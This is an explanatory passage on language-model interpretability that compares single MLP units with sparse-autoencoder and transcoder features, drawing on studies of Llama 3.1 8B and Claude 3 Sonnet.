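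Single units sometimes had clear roles on other tasks. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. Changing only the strength of unit 8079 in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. On 10,000 addition problems, they found a unit for each possible last digit of the sum. Given a random pair of sums, one ending in that digit and one not, the unit's estimated influence could be used to tell which was which at least 90% of the time.

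Working with units still required some manual effort. Arora and colleagues removed 12 units from their analyses of questions because they were active on every dataset and at many positions. Automated descriptions were also unreliable. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the most influential unit at the subject was unit 12056 in layer 19. Its descriptions mentioned the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers had to read the examples to notice that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English.

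### The case for features

The best-known evidence for features comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), which studied Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the features it examined, no unit had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random units, the features were significantly easier to interpret. The units typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

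These findings are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examines whether a typical feature or unit has one clear meaning across varied text, while Arora and colleagues measure how many features or units it takes to reproduce a behaviour, mostly on sentences from fixed templates. A few hundred units can determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are" even if most of them also respond to other things. The evidence for features is more relevant to following a subject through an unfamiliar text. Units may be enough to explain one prediction at one prefix, with the advantage that they are the model's exact values.

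The newest comparison suggests that the two overlap more than the 82% figure implies. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 openly available transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. He counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its input weights and output vector both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single unit. In late layers, these features made up over half of all feature activations. They also reappeared across separate training runs and accounted for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model. Other features varied more from run to run and had moved less from their random starting weights.

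The 82% figure counts each feature in one model's residual stream equally, while Piotrowski's figure counts activations, so frequently active features weigh more. Piotrowski also calls for better ways to identify the parts of the computation that single units don't capture, which leaves a role for features that match no unit. Before following a transcoder feature through a text, it helps to compare its weights with those of the units in the same layer. If one unit matches closely, its activation gives nearly the same time course without the reconstruction error. If none does, training a second transcoder and looking for the same feature there would show whether the feature is stable enough to follow.
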